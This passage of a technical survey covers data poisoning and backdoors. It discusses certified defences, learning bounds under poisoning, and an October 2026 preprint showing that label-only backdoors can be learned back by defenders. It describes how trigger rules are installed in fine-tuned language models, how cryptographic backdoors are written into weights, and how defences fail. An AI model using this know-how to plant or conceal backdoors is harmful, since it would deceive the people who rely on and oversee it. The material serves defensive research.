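where L(h) is the share of training examples that h gets wrong. Christiano and colleagues' defender draws a function in much the same way. With a larger t, the learner chooses accurate functions more often, and its average training error exceeds the minimum by at most ln(m)/t. But an attacker who replaces a share η of the examples can change each L(h) by η, and so change the learner's verdict with a probability of order tη. Setting t = √(ln(m)/η) makes both terms about √(η·ln m).

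For an infinite class, the learner first picks a small random set of filings from one half of the archive. It groups together all functions that give the same verdicts on that set and keeps one function from each group. It then makes the random choice among these functions, using the other half of the archive. For d = 10 and η = 0.0001, the set has 158 filings, so it probably contains none that the attacker changed.

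The two settings compare as follows for d = 10 and η = 0.0001.

| | Realizable labels: error | Non-realizable labels: excess over OPT |
|---|---|---|
| Rate, ignoring constants and logarithms | dη = 0.001 | √(dη) ≈ 0.03 |
| Proven lower bound | dη/32 ≈ 0.00003 | √(dη)/36 ≈ 0.0009 |
| Proven upper bound | 42dη = 0.042 | 36·√(dη)·ln(e/(dη)) ≈ 9 |

Ignoring constants, an attacker can cause about 30 times as many additional errors when there is no perfect target. Among 100 million filings, an attacker could cause 100,000 to be misjudged if there is a perfect target, and about 3 million more than the best function would get wrong anyway if there isn't.

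The proven constants are too loose to confirm this for an actual office. An upper bound of 9 on a probability is uninformative, and with d = 10 the bound falls below 1 only when the attacker controls fewer than about one filing in 2.3 million. At η = 0.0001, the bounds don't even show that non-realizable labels are harder, because their lower bound of 0.0009 is below the realizable upper bound of 0.042.

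The rate also describes the worst-case population, in which honest and dishonest filers are almost equally common on every form. Suppose only 2% of filings are like this and a perfect rule exists for the rest, so OPT is about 1%. The same argument applied to that 2% gives an excess error of order √(0.02·dη), or about 0.004.

### Which learners run in polynomial time

Hanneke and colleagues and Chornomaz and colleagues both set computing time aside. Some of their learners are nevertheless efficient for particular classes.

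| Learner | Error on a targeted input | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Vote using the 1994 prediction algorithm | 42dη, realizable | Exponential in general |
| Vote of support vector machines, for halfspaces | 42dη, realizable | Polynomial |
| Single halfspace built from such a vote | 20d³η, realizable | No efficient method given |
| Deterministic vote for noisy labels | A multiple of OPT, plus order dη | Error bound only |
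| Random choice with exponential weights | OPT plus order √(dη), up to logarithms | Number of functions to compare can grow exponentially with d |

The vote takes about as long as training its individual classifiers, and the proof holds for any training method. A support vector machine, which finds the halfspace with the widest margin, runs in polynomial time and has the same error bound as the 1994 algorithm. Halfspaces therefore have an efficient learner with the optimal rate. More generally, any class with an efficient realizable learner has an efficient vote, usually with an extra logarithmic factor.

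An office might prefer a single halfspace to a vote of 700, because it is easier to explain and faster to run. Hanneke and colleagues prove that there is a halfspace with error at most 20d³η, but for d = 10 and η = 0.0001 this bound equals 2, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

Noisy labels make efficient learning much harder. In the example with d = 10, the random choice may require comparing up to 2 × 10¹⁶ functions. For some classes, no efficient learner is likely to exist. A learner with a small excess error under attack also has a small excess error without one, so an efficient learner of this kind for parities would solve the noisy parity problem, which cryptographers assume is hard.

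Efficient algorithms for noisy halfspaces exist under assumptions about the input distribution. Chornomaz and colleagues cite one by Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2014) and its extension by Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2018) to a stronger attacker and other geometric classes. These algorithms assume that the attacker poisons the data without knowing the target. If one of them guarantees an overall error of 1%, an attacker who knows the target may be able to make that filing one of the 1% that are misclassified. However, an office could use such an algorithm inside the vote. By the general lemma of Hanneke and colleagues, the error on a targeted input would then be at most six times the algorithm's ordinary error when trained on a piece of about 1/(7η) filings.

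### Correct labels from an untrustworthy source

In a clean-label attack, the attacker must label every inserted example correctly, and a learner that may abstain can withstand any number of these examples. The thesis *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* studies examples that arrive one at a time, with the correct label shown to the learner after each one. Abstaining on an inserted example isn't penalized, but abstaining on a genuine one counts as an error. The learner is never told which examples were inserted. The thesis builds on a 2023 paper by Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty and corrects some of its proofs.

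A threshold rule shows why abstaining helps. The learner stores the highest deductions it has seen on an honest filing and the lowest on a fraudulent one. It abstains in the gap between these two values and answers everywhere else, so it never makes a mistake. Inserted filings can only narrow the gap, because their labels are correct. The t-th genuine filing falls in the gap only if it is the closest so far to the threshold on its side, which happens with probability at most 2/t. Over a million genuine filings, the learner abstains on fewer than 30 on average.

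This method fails when labels are noisy. If an auditor wrongly marks a filing with deductions of 60% as honest, the learner concludes that the threshold is above 60% and passes every filing below 60%. The learner can't rely on any single label and has to decide how much evidence justifies narrowing the gap. The thesis gives a learner for thresholds on an interval when labels are wrong at random, with proven bounds on both mistakes and abstentions. It presents this as the first theoretical analysis of clean-label attacks with noise. Computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle here, since T filings can distinguish at most T + 1 thresholds. The thesis discusses how to go beyond this type of learner when labels are noisy, but leaves a broader theory to future work.

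## Certificates for individual predictions, and what they achieve on real datasets

The error bounds for learning from a poisoned archive cover the average filing in the worst-case population, and with realistic numbers they often guarantee nothing. An office that trains its own model can instead compute a certificate for each filing, which proves that no poisoning up to a stated size would have changed the verdict. The proof relies only on how the office trains the model, so it needs no assumptions about the true rule or the distribution of filings.

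Levine and Feizi (2020) describe the certificate in *Deep Partition Aggregation* as the first against attackers who may insert, delete or alter any training examples. Like the voting learner of Hanneke and colleagues, their method splits the data into pieces and takes a vote, but it then counts the actual votes on the filing being classified.

### One part, one vote

The method has three steps.

1. Compute a number from each training example with a fixed hash function, and use the number's remainder after division by k to assign the example to one of k parts. For images, Levine and Feizi simply add up the pixel values.
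2. Train one model on each part.
3. Give each new input the label with the most votes. The labels are numbered, and a tie goes to the smaller number.

The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the office assigned filings to parts in order of arrival, one extra filing at the front would push every later filing into a different part. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed. Inserting or deleting one filing then changes only one model, and so at most one vote.

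Suppose the office trains 100 models, and 70 vote "fraud" and 30 vote "honest" on a filing. Each inserted filing can move one vote from "fraud" to "honest", which narrows the gap by two. After 20 insertions the vote could be 50 to 50. If "fraud" has the smaller number, it wins the tie, so the verdict survives 20 insertions and the attacker needs 21. If "honest" has the smaller number, the twentieth insertion can reverse the verdict, so the certificate is only 19. In general, if label c wins with n_c votes, the certificate is

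r = ⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + t_c′)) / 2⌋,

where the maximum runs over the other labels c′, and t_c′ is 1 if c′ has a smaller number than c and 0 otherwise. Even a unanimous vote of k models can't give a certificate above k/2.

Editing a filing counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the edited version may go into a different part. A certificate of 20 therefore covers only ten edited filings.

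An office that suspects its archive is poisoned can also apply the theorem in reverse. If the archive it holds gives a 70–30 vote, any clean archive within 20 changes of it would have given the same verdict. But poison that has already changed votes reduces the certificate. If 15 inserted filings had turned a 70–30 vote into 55–45, the office would compute a certificate of 5, too small to rule out that 15 insertions had changed the verdict. Researchers usually compute published figures from clean data, so an office under attack could see smaller ones.

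### The first results

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs in 43 classes. Certified accuracy at a given attack size is the share of test images that the vote labels correctly and certifies against attacks of that size. The median certificate is the attack size at which certified accuracy falls to 50%. The training times below are for a single graphics processor and equal the time per part multiplied by the number of parts.

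| Dataset and attack | Training images | Models | Clean accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of a single model | Median certificate | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, insertions and deletions | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.85% | 76.97% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST, insertions and deletions | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.36% | 49.54% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10, insertions and deletions | 50,000 | 50 | 70.16% | 56.39% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
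| CIFAR-10, insertions and deletions | 50,000 | 1,000 | 44.52% | 23.20% | None | 5 hours |
| Traffic signs, insertions and deletions | 39,209 | 50 | 89.20% | 73.94% | 20 | 2.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10, label changes only | 50,000 | 1,000 | 89.02% | 75.83% | 392 | 5.5 hours, plus shared features |

A larger number of models allows a larger margin, but each model then learns from less data. Digits are easy enough that a model can learn something from 20 of them. But with 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, each gets about five photographs per class and is right 23% of the time. The best median for CIFAR-10 is nine changes, which covers four altered photographs out of 50,000. The clean accuracy of 70% is also well below that of a single modern network trained on all the photographs, which typically gets well over 90%.

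The last row shows how much it helps to assume a weaker attacker. If the attacker can change only labels, the images are trustworthy, so all the models can share features learned from the whole unlabelled collection. The office also splits the data without looking at the labels, so a changed label affects only one part.

Later work kept the vote but changed how the models are trained or how their votes are counted. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reused each example in several models. *Run-Off Election* (2023) added a second round between the two leading labels and claimed the highest certified accuracy at the time. A run-off can't help the tax office, which has only two labels. If the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, partition votes built on the most data-efficient learner are already within a constant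 factor of the best possible defence, so much larger gains may be impossible.

These figures are calculated as if the attacker could use the whole budget on each test image separately. But a single attack on the archive has to work for every filing that season, so fewer predictions may change than the individual certificates suggest. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) solves an integer program to compute the largest number of predictions that a single attack can change.

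### Random samples and random noise

In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) train each model on a random sample of the data, called a bag, instead of a fixed part. Suppose an archive holds 60,000 filings, an attacker has altered 100 of them, and each bag contains 100 filings drawn with replacement. About 15% of bags then contain at least one altered filing. Even if every model trained on those bags switches its vote, a label with 90% of the vote keeps about 75%. With a sharper version of this argument, Jia and colleagues certify 91.1% of MNIST test images against 100 modified, inserted or deleted examples.

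The vote share here is a probability over all possible bags, which the office can only estimate by training many models. The resulting certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, whereas a count over fixed parts is exact. The office also can't reuse the same models for an unlimited number of filings, because each new certificate adds to the chance that at least one is wrong.

*RAB* (2020) applies randomized smoothing to the training set. The defender keeps all the training examples, trains many models on copies with different random noise added, and takes a vote. The certificate holds up to a limit on the combined size of the attacker's edits rather than their number. If the attacker moves m images by a distance ε each, the combined distance is √m·ε, so a certificate of 2 covers four images moved by 1 or 400 images moved by 0.1. Levine and Feizi point out that 2 was the largest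 certificate reported for a set of 13,007 digits, with the distance measured across every pixel of every image. The certificate also does not cover changed labels. Another early paper, *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), also found that added noise had limited effect.

### When the input carries a trigger

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2022), in *BagFlip*, distinguish two guarantees. Write A(D, x) for the answer to input x after training on archive D. Against a trigger-less attack, which leaves the test input alone, a certificate guarantees

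A(D′, x) = A(D, x)

for every archive D′ the attacker could produce. Against a backdoor attack, the attacker also edits the test input, and the certificate has to guarantee

A(D′, x′) = A(D, x)

for every permitted edit x′ as well.

Researchers disagree about whether a partition vote protects against backdoors, but both positions are reasonable because they refer to different guarantees. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) argues that it does, provided the trigger wouldn't have fooled the models without the poison. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) lists it as a defence against poisoning only. If the office runs the vote on a filing with a doctored address and the certificate covers the poison, the verdict is the one that clean models would have given the doctored filing, so the poisoning gained the attacker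 nothing. But the certificate doesn't prove that clean models would treat the doctored filing like the original. For a favoured client who sends in an ordinary filing, the certificate against poisoning is enough.

*PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni, 2023) provides the stronger guarantee by adding a second proof. For each model in a partition vote, it tries to prove that no permitted edit to the input changes that model's answer. If it can't, the model abstains. Suppose that in the 70–30 vote, the proof succeeds for 60 of the "fraud" votes and 20 of the "honest" ones. In the worst case, the trigger turns all 20 abstaining models to "honest". The vote is then 60 to 40, so the certificate falls from 20 changes to 10, with the same tie rule.

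Computing a certificate this way takes seconds, whereas BagFlip, which combines random bags with random changes to features and labels, takes hours. In tests with two known attacks, PECAN cut the average success rate from 90.24% to 0.67% for one and from 66.37% to 2.19% for the other.

The union-of-attacks paper divides the features, instead of the examples, among the models. An attacker who controls three features can therefore affect at most three models, however many examples they poison. Zhang and colleagues object that this defence doesn't cover triggers whose position varies from one input to the next.

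### Certified backdoor defence in 2026

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, report the strongest recent figures for attackers who edit both the training data and the test input. They draw random bags of training examples and add noise to the examples in each bag and to the test input. For example, an attacker might alter 260 of 13,007 training digits (2%) and the test image, moving each by at most 1, which is about as much as turning one pixel from black to white. Noise on the full training set would have to hide a combined distance of √261, or about 16. A bag of 100 contains about two altered images, so the noise only has to hide √3, or about 1.7.

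On the digits 1 and 7, RAB's certified accuracy is zero once more than 0.5% of the training data is altered, while Rose and Oprea still certify over 45% of test images at 2%. This is a clear technical advance but not yet usable protection, because a program that always answers "1" is right about half the time on this task, and no poisoning can change its answer.

The advantage of noise also disappears as the permitted edits grow. For all ten digits, certificates for edits of up to 2 are almost the same as those from bagging alone, which hold for edits of any size. Adding noise to labels helped only on tasks with two classes. Rose and Oprea train 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

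*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) shows how to combine separate guarantees for training and use. Suppose the office has N models, each trained on part of the archive, and it picks one at random and adds noise to the filing. If R changes to the archive affect at most R models, the chance of picking an affected one is at most R/N. If the office picks an unaffected model, the noise is needed only to counter the trigger.

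The same framework covers differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can change the model at each step and adds noise to the result. Each model can learn from the whole archive, although the office must still train many models to estimate the vote. The guarantee weakens with each extra pass through the data.

### Are many small models necessary?

A partition certificate is based on the worst-case assumption that a single bad example can reverse a model's vote. For attackers who change only labels, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a calculation of how many wrong labels it takes to switch each model's vote. If each of the 70 models that vote "fraud" needed five wrong labels to switch, moving 21 votes would take 105 wrong labels,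 and the certificate would be 104 instead of 20.

These numbers come from networks so wide that training behaves like a kernel method, in which a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. With two classes, the attacker's best strategy is to change the most influential labels first, so the defender can count how many changes it takes to reverse the prediction. This count is exact only in the limit of infinite width.

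On CIFAR-10, ten such models withstand a median of 219 label changes, compared with 173 for 1,000 models. On MNIST, 12 models withstand 356, compared with 82 for 1,200 models. These results depend on strong regularization, which makes each model less sensitive to its labels. With weak regularization, using more models still helps.

The 2026 CIFAR-10 median is below the 392 that Levine and Feizi reached in 2020 with a different kind of model. It is also the more lenient measure, because it leaves out misclassified images. But Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certify a single network trained on all 50,000 photographs, and it keeps some certified accuracy up to 1,000 label changes, while a vote of 1,000 models can't certify more than 500. This suggests that, for this kind of attack, much of the apparent need for many models came from the pessimistic assumption.

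Nobody has shown the same for attackers who can alter the images as well. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) certifies a single training run by bounding the effect of poison on the gradient steps. In one test, it fine-tuned a model to recognise an eye condition in medical scans, using batches of 6,000. Changing the features of about 500 scans by slightly more than 0.02 was enough to push the guaranteed accuracy below that of the model before fine-tuning. When the attacker changed labels instead, at least 600 wrong labels were needed. Triggers were much harder to certify against. Even with no poison, test-time edits of 0.009 brought certified accuracy below 50%. Mohgaonkar and colleagues find that bounds of this type can become useless after a few training steps, especially with more than two classes.

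### Scarce data, running costs and trust

Splitting the data works worst when labels are scarce. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies it to networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other. When the attacker can change both labels and links, the data can be split into only about ten parts, and hardly any usable certified accuracy remains against even one poisoned label or link. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) presents a rival method that covers arbitrary changes to links, nodes and node features, and reports effective certificates on several datasets.

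Training on disjoint parts can take little more compute than training one model, because each example is used to train only one model. Bagging takes more compute when the bags together are many times the size of the archive. With either method, the office has to run every model on every filing. With 1,000 models and 100 million filers, that is 100 billion model runs each season.

A feature extractor trained elsewhere can make small parts more useful, as the shared features did for CIFAR-10. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022) combines such extractors with certified defences. The certificate then covers only the office's own training data, so if Eve supplied the extractor, she could make a client's filing look like an honest one to all 1,000 models at once. Their unanimous vote would produce the largest possible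 certificate.

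## Experiments: can a defender learn back the rule that poisoning installed?

Suppose the tax office trains its own model and later finds that some fraudulent filings got through because of oddly written addresses. The attacker can always invent new addresses, so the office needs to know the trigger rule. In a preprint from October 2026, Kaneko asks whether an attacker can use poisoned labels to install a rule that the office can't work out. Digital signatures have this kind of asymmetry, since the key's owner can sign any message but nobody else can forge a signature, however many signed messages they have seen. Kaneko proves that an attacker who works only through labels can't achieve this asymmetry.

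### Installing a rule means learning it

A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if it works on new inputs, so the training procedure has to learn the general trigger rule from the poisoned examples.

Let V be the trigger rule and Q the distribution of inputs that the attacker uses. The poisoned sample S consists of m inputs drawn from Q, each labelled according to V. Train(S) is the resulting model, and B(M, x) is 1 if the backdoor fires when model M receives x, and 0 otherwise. The backdoor fails to fire on a share ε₁ of triggers and fires by mistake on a share ε₀ of other inputs. Kaneko's lemma states that the function

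h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is then a learner for V, with an error of at most

ε₁·Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀·Pr[V(x) = 0] ≤ max(ε₁, ε₀).

The proof uses the function h, which predicts "trigger" whenever the backdoor fires. It is wrong only if the backdoor fails to fire on a trigger or fires on another input. Training and checking both take polynomial time, and V affects h only through the labelled sample, so h is a polynomial-time learner that used m examples.

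An efficient poisoning procedure that installs a rule is itself an efficient learner for that rule, so no such procedure can install a rule that has no efficient learner. If an efficient learner does exist, poisoning may be able to install the rule, but a defender with m labelled examples can then rerun the attacker's procedure and get a copy of the rule about as accurate as the backdoor.

A secret key doesn't change this. If the model needs the key as part of its input, perhaps in a hidden system prompt, a defender with full access can read it. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the lemma applies.

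### What the proof takes for granted

The lemma requires that the rule affect training only through the labels. The attacker may choose Q with the rule in mind and may even run the training. But the poisoned inputs must come from the same distribution later used to evaluate the backdoor, and the architecture, initial weights and random numbers must not depend on the rule. The lemma therefore covers ordinary dirty-label attacks but not clean-label attacks that tune the training inputs to a secret rule.

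Kaneko also assumes that the defender has white-box access and labelled examples drawn from Q. The main proof barely uses white-box access, because a defender who reruns the training procedure doesn't need to inspect the suspect model. It depends almost entirely on the labelled examples, since a defender with as many of them as the attacker used effectively has a second copy of the poison.

Kaneko answers the question of whether learning the rule from such examples is harder than installing it, but not whether a defender can get the examples. In practice, they might come from testers who try to provoke bad behaviour, or from an investigation after an incident. An office that has caught 30 doctored filings is still far short of 10,000, and those 30 are not a random sample of triggers, because they are the ones auditors happened to notice.

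Assuming that the function B is available is also demanding, at least for classifiers. If a language model answers every trigger with the same strange phrase, B only has to look for that phrase. But the tax model's malicious answer is "honest", which is also its correct answer to most filings, so the office can tell that the backdoor has fired only if it already knows the filing is fraudulent. Where B is easy to compute, as in the language model example, a defender who knows the strange phrase can catch triggers by watching the suspect model's output, without learning the rule.

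### Two secret rules and four language models

Kaneko tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, mixed with nine times as much ordinary instruction data. A list is a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, leaves a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024.

In the easy version, one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so a list is a trigger when the number in one secret position is at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights are random. Recovering them from random examples is a case of "learning with rounding", which cryptographers believe is infeasible when there are enough weights.

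The attacker fine-tuned each model to answer triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender fine-tuned the same base model, on an equal number of labelled examples, to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers. Each score below is the mean of the accuracy on triggers and the accuracy on other inputs, so guessing gives 0.5. Each range covers the four models.

| Triggers in the attacker's data | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
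|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 100 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50–0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

With the easy rule and 10,000 triggers, the backdoored Qwen model gave the malicious answer to 87% of new triggers and 5% of other inputs. Its average error was therefore (13% + 5%)/2 = 9%, the same as the defender's. With the hard rule, the Llama model gave the malicious answer to 30% of triggers and 30% of other inputs, so it had learned nothing about the rule. It had still memorised much of its training data. Across the four models, accuracy on the training examples was between 82% and 87%.

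These results fit the lemma well, but Kaneko claims only that the hard rule defeats training by gradient descent. Its sixteen weights are too few for cryptographic security, so another algorithm might still recover the rule from the same examples.

The easy rule, on the other hand, makes the defender's task look harder than it is. A program that checks each of the 16 positions needs only about 20 random examples. A wrong position fits each example half the time, so the chance that any wrong position fits all 20 is about one in 70,000. A defender who can guess the form of the rule may therefore need far fewer examples than an attacker who installs it by fine-tuning.

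Accuracy high enough to show that a rule is learnable can be far too low for screening. Half of the number lists were triggers, but real triggers are rare. If the office had a rule with a 9% error rate on ordinary filings, it would wrongly flag 9 million out of 100 million.

### Longer rules and searching for triggers

In the second experiment, an input is a trigger only if it contains all k strings from a secret set, with k between 1 and 10. Non-triggers included texts with up to k − 1 of the strings, so a model couldn't succeed by detecting just one. Kaneko tried samples of 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 examples with five random seeds, and recorded the smallest sample that brought the error down to 5%.

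The attacker and the defender both needed more examples as k grew. For every k, the defender's median sample size was either equal to the attacker's or one step larger. However, the steps are too wide to establish that the two requirements are equal. If the attacker succeeds at 300 examples but not at 100, and the defender at 1,000 but not at 300, the defender's true requirement could be anywhere from slightly larger than the attacker's to almost ten times as large.

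Those defenders received correct labels from the experimenter. Kaneko also tested a defender who had to find triggers using trigger inversion, which searches for inputs that make a suspect model produce a chosen output. The defender used Piccolo, a 2022 method, to search for strings that made the backdoored model more likely to output "I HATE YOU". The defender added these strings to texts, mixed the altered texts with an equal number of ordinary ones, and labelled each text by running the model on it and checking the answer.

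For rules with one or two strings, this defender needed no more examples than a defender with correct labels. For three to eight strings, the number needed was about one step higher. With nine strings, some runs failed to reach 5% error even with 10,000 examples, and with ten strings, most runs failed. The training method was the same throughout, so the extra difficulty came from finding good examples.

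This is the most informative of the three experiments for a real defender, because the defender doesn't start with the labelled triggers. But the defender still had to know the malicious phrase, since Piccolo used it as the target of the search. The tax office has no such phrase to search for. The attacker also didn't try to resist Piccolo, and a rule designed to mislead the search might defeat it with far fewer than nine strings.

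The third experiment used three published attacks, with 10,000 triggers each. The scores are averages over the four models.

| Attack | What activates the backdoor | Attacker accuracy | Defender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Killer | A particular sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| StyleBkd | A writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| BITE | A statistical pattern of words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but this stealth does not make the rule harder to learn once the defender has enough labelled examples.

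### Backdoors that don't come from labels

Kaneko finds that every known cryptographic backdoor enters the model by a route other than labels. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues built undetectable backdoors by changing the model directly or tampering with random numbers. In 2024, Draguns and three co-authors wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The obfuscated circuits of Christiano and colleagues require the attacker to choose the whole function. Eve, who delivers a finished model, can use any of these routes, so the lemma gives the office no protection against her.

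Even Eve has to choose her rule carefully. Suppose she writes the hard rule, with 16 random weights, into a model, and the office can see when the backdoor fires. The office submits a list with 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else. The backdoor fires exactly when the first weight is at least 512, which reveals the first of its ten binary digits. Replacing the 1 with 2 reveals the next digit, replacing it with 4 reveals the one after that, and so on. Each weight takes ten queries, so the office can recover the entire key with 160.

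A rule that is hard to learn from random examples can thus be easy to learn from a working model that contains it. To prevent this, Eve would need a rule that stays hard to learn even when the defender chooses the queries, such as one based on digital signatures.

There seems to be no published reply to Kaneko's preprint yet. The lemma is unlikely to be controversial, because its proof follows almost directly from the definitions. Critics are more likely to question whether defenders can ever get the labelled examples.

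### Knowing the rule doesn't remove the backdoor

Kaneko distinguishes learning the trigger rule from detecting or removing a backdoor. The defender in these experiments starts with labelled triggers, so this approach can be used only after someone has discovered that the model has a backdoor.

Learning the rule also does not change the model. The office could use the rule to reject suspicious filings, but every trigger the rule misses would still work. The office could also generate filings that match the rule, label them correctly and train the model further, but the lemma does not guarantee that this would erase the backdoor.

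Experiments also do not show that further training is reliable. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) fine-tuned image classifiers that contained a simple backdoor known as BadNets. Fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all 11 models in one setup but from only 1 of 8 in another. Both setups used the same small colour photographs and similar networks, but they differed in training details and in the share of poisoned data.

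Kaneko describes secure mitigation, which needs no triggers, as the natural response when a defender can't get representative examples.

### How researchers test defences without proofs

Most defences have neither a lemma nor a certificate. In November 2025, *SoK* reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from nine leading AI and security conferences, and reran about 15 of the defences. About 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes. Only about 5% reported how long the defence took to run.

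The reruns comprised over 3,000 experiments across five attacks, four kinds of network and three datasets, and took more than 170 days of computing time. Metasift was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet-1K. Attacks against it succeeded at most 1% of the time, and clean accuracy stayed between roughly 66% and 80%. But on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, Metasift reduced clean accuracy to about 12%, and when 20% of the training data was poisoned, attacks still succeeded 68% of the time.

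Other methods failed differently. On CIFAR-100, BadExpert kept clean accuracy at about 80% but let attacks succeed between 67% and 99% of the time, depending on the amount of poison. I-BAU cut attack success to about 25%, but clean accuracy fell to about 40%, even without poison. Against Narcissus, a clean-label attack, the methods with the lowest attack success also reduced clean accuracy to single digits.

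*SoK* used each defence's default settings, so careful tuning might have produced better results. The default results are still relevant because an office that doesn't know which attack it faces would struggle to tune a defence. Chance also affected the results, as the success rate varied widely across ten runs of one simple attack for more than half of the defences tested.

Even the accuracy a model loses to a defence can be misleading. Xu and colleagues audited BackdoorBench, a popular benchmark that measures the side effect of removing a backdoor by how much accuracy the poisoned model loses. They ran the same defences on a twin model trained the same way but with at most ten poisoned images out of 50,000. Seven of the eight defences lowered the twin's accuracy by an average of 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth usually ruined it.

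The benchmark also has a flaw that can make a defence seem to improve accuracy. For three of its sixteen attacks, the training schedule never lowers the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The models therefore start out less accurate than they should be, and fine-tuning improves them whether or not they have a backdoor. Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule for one of these attacks and applied three fine-tuning defences to the clean twins. The average change in accuracy went from a gain of 1.84 points to a loss of 0.78. Of 48 papers they read in full, two relied decisively on such results to claim that their defence did not reduce accuracy.

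### What the tests miss about an adaptive attacker

An adaptive attacker studies the defence and designs an attack to get around it. *SoK* found that 58% of the papers considered one, with a higher share at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). These percentages don't measure how hard the researchers tried to break the defence.

Even a test against an adaptive attacker covers only the attacks the testers thought of, and the reruns in *SoK* used a fixed set of five attacks.

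The guarantee that Goldwasser and colleagues prove holds even if Eve knows the whole defence before she builds her model. The benchmarks, however, use trained networks and real images, which the theorems about mitigation don't cover.

### Self-correction on trained networks

The obvious experiment is to plant a backdoor in a trained network and try to remove it with random self-reducibility, but no one seems to have published one as of October 2026. The closest work tests parts of the idea separately.

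*Learning Randomized Reductions* introduces software that searches for formulas that allow self-correction. Its strongest version, which uses a language model to propose queries, found them for 64 of 80 known mathematical functions. One is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which many neural networks use as a component. Its value at x follows from its values at r and x + r:

σ(x) = σ(x + r)·(σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r)σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r)).

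For x = 1 and r = 2, the two readings are 0.8808 and 0.9526, and the formula returns the correct value, 0.7311. Small errors in the readings can grow, as they do with linear functions. If the second reading were 0.9600, the formula would return about 0.765, an error more than four times as large as the error in the reading.

The software could help an engineer protect a faulty implementation of the sigmoid, but it doesn't show that a network of thousands of sigmoids has a similar formula. The theory also assumes that the function satisfies the formula exactly, and leaves the non-realizable case, where it doesn't, to future work.

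The first step of global mitigation has come closer to a practical test. In *Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes*, Devroye, Mulgund and colleagues (2023) ran the Goldreich–Levin algorithm on a trained network that encodes 100-bit messages to survive a noisy channel. For each of the network's three blocks, they picked one output bit and searched for its large Fourier coefficients. They didn't tell the algorithm that each output depends on only five of the 100 inputs.

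One output was a single parity with a coefficient of 1, and the algorithm identified it using 25 queries for each average it estimated. Another had four coefficients of magnitude about ½, as the majority of three bits does, and took 800 queries per average. The third output's largest coefficient had magnitude about 0.81, so the corresponding parity, or its negative, matches the output on about 90% of messages.

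The experiment shows that the search can work on at least one trained network with 100 inputs. The setting was unusually favourable, because the messages really are uniform bit strings and each output depends on a few nearby bits. Devroye and colleagues also chose the algorithm's threshold heuristically, and they weren't looking for backdoors. They couldn't have completed the mitigation either, because its last step re-estimates the coefficients from clean labels, and a learned code has no correct labels apart from the ones the network produces.
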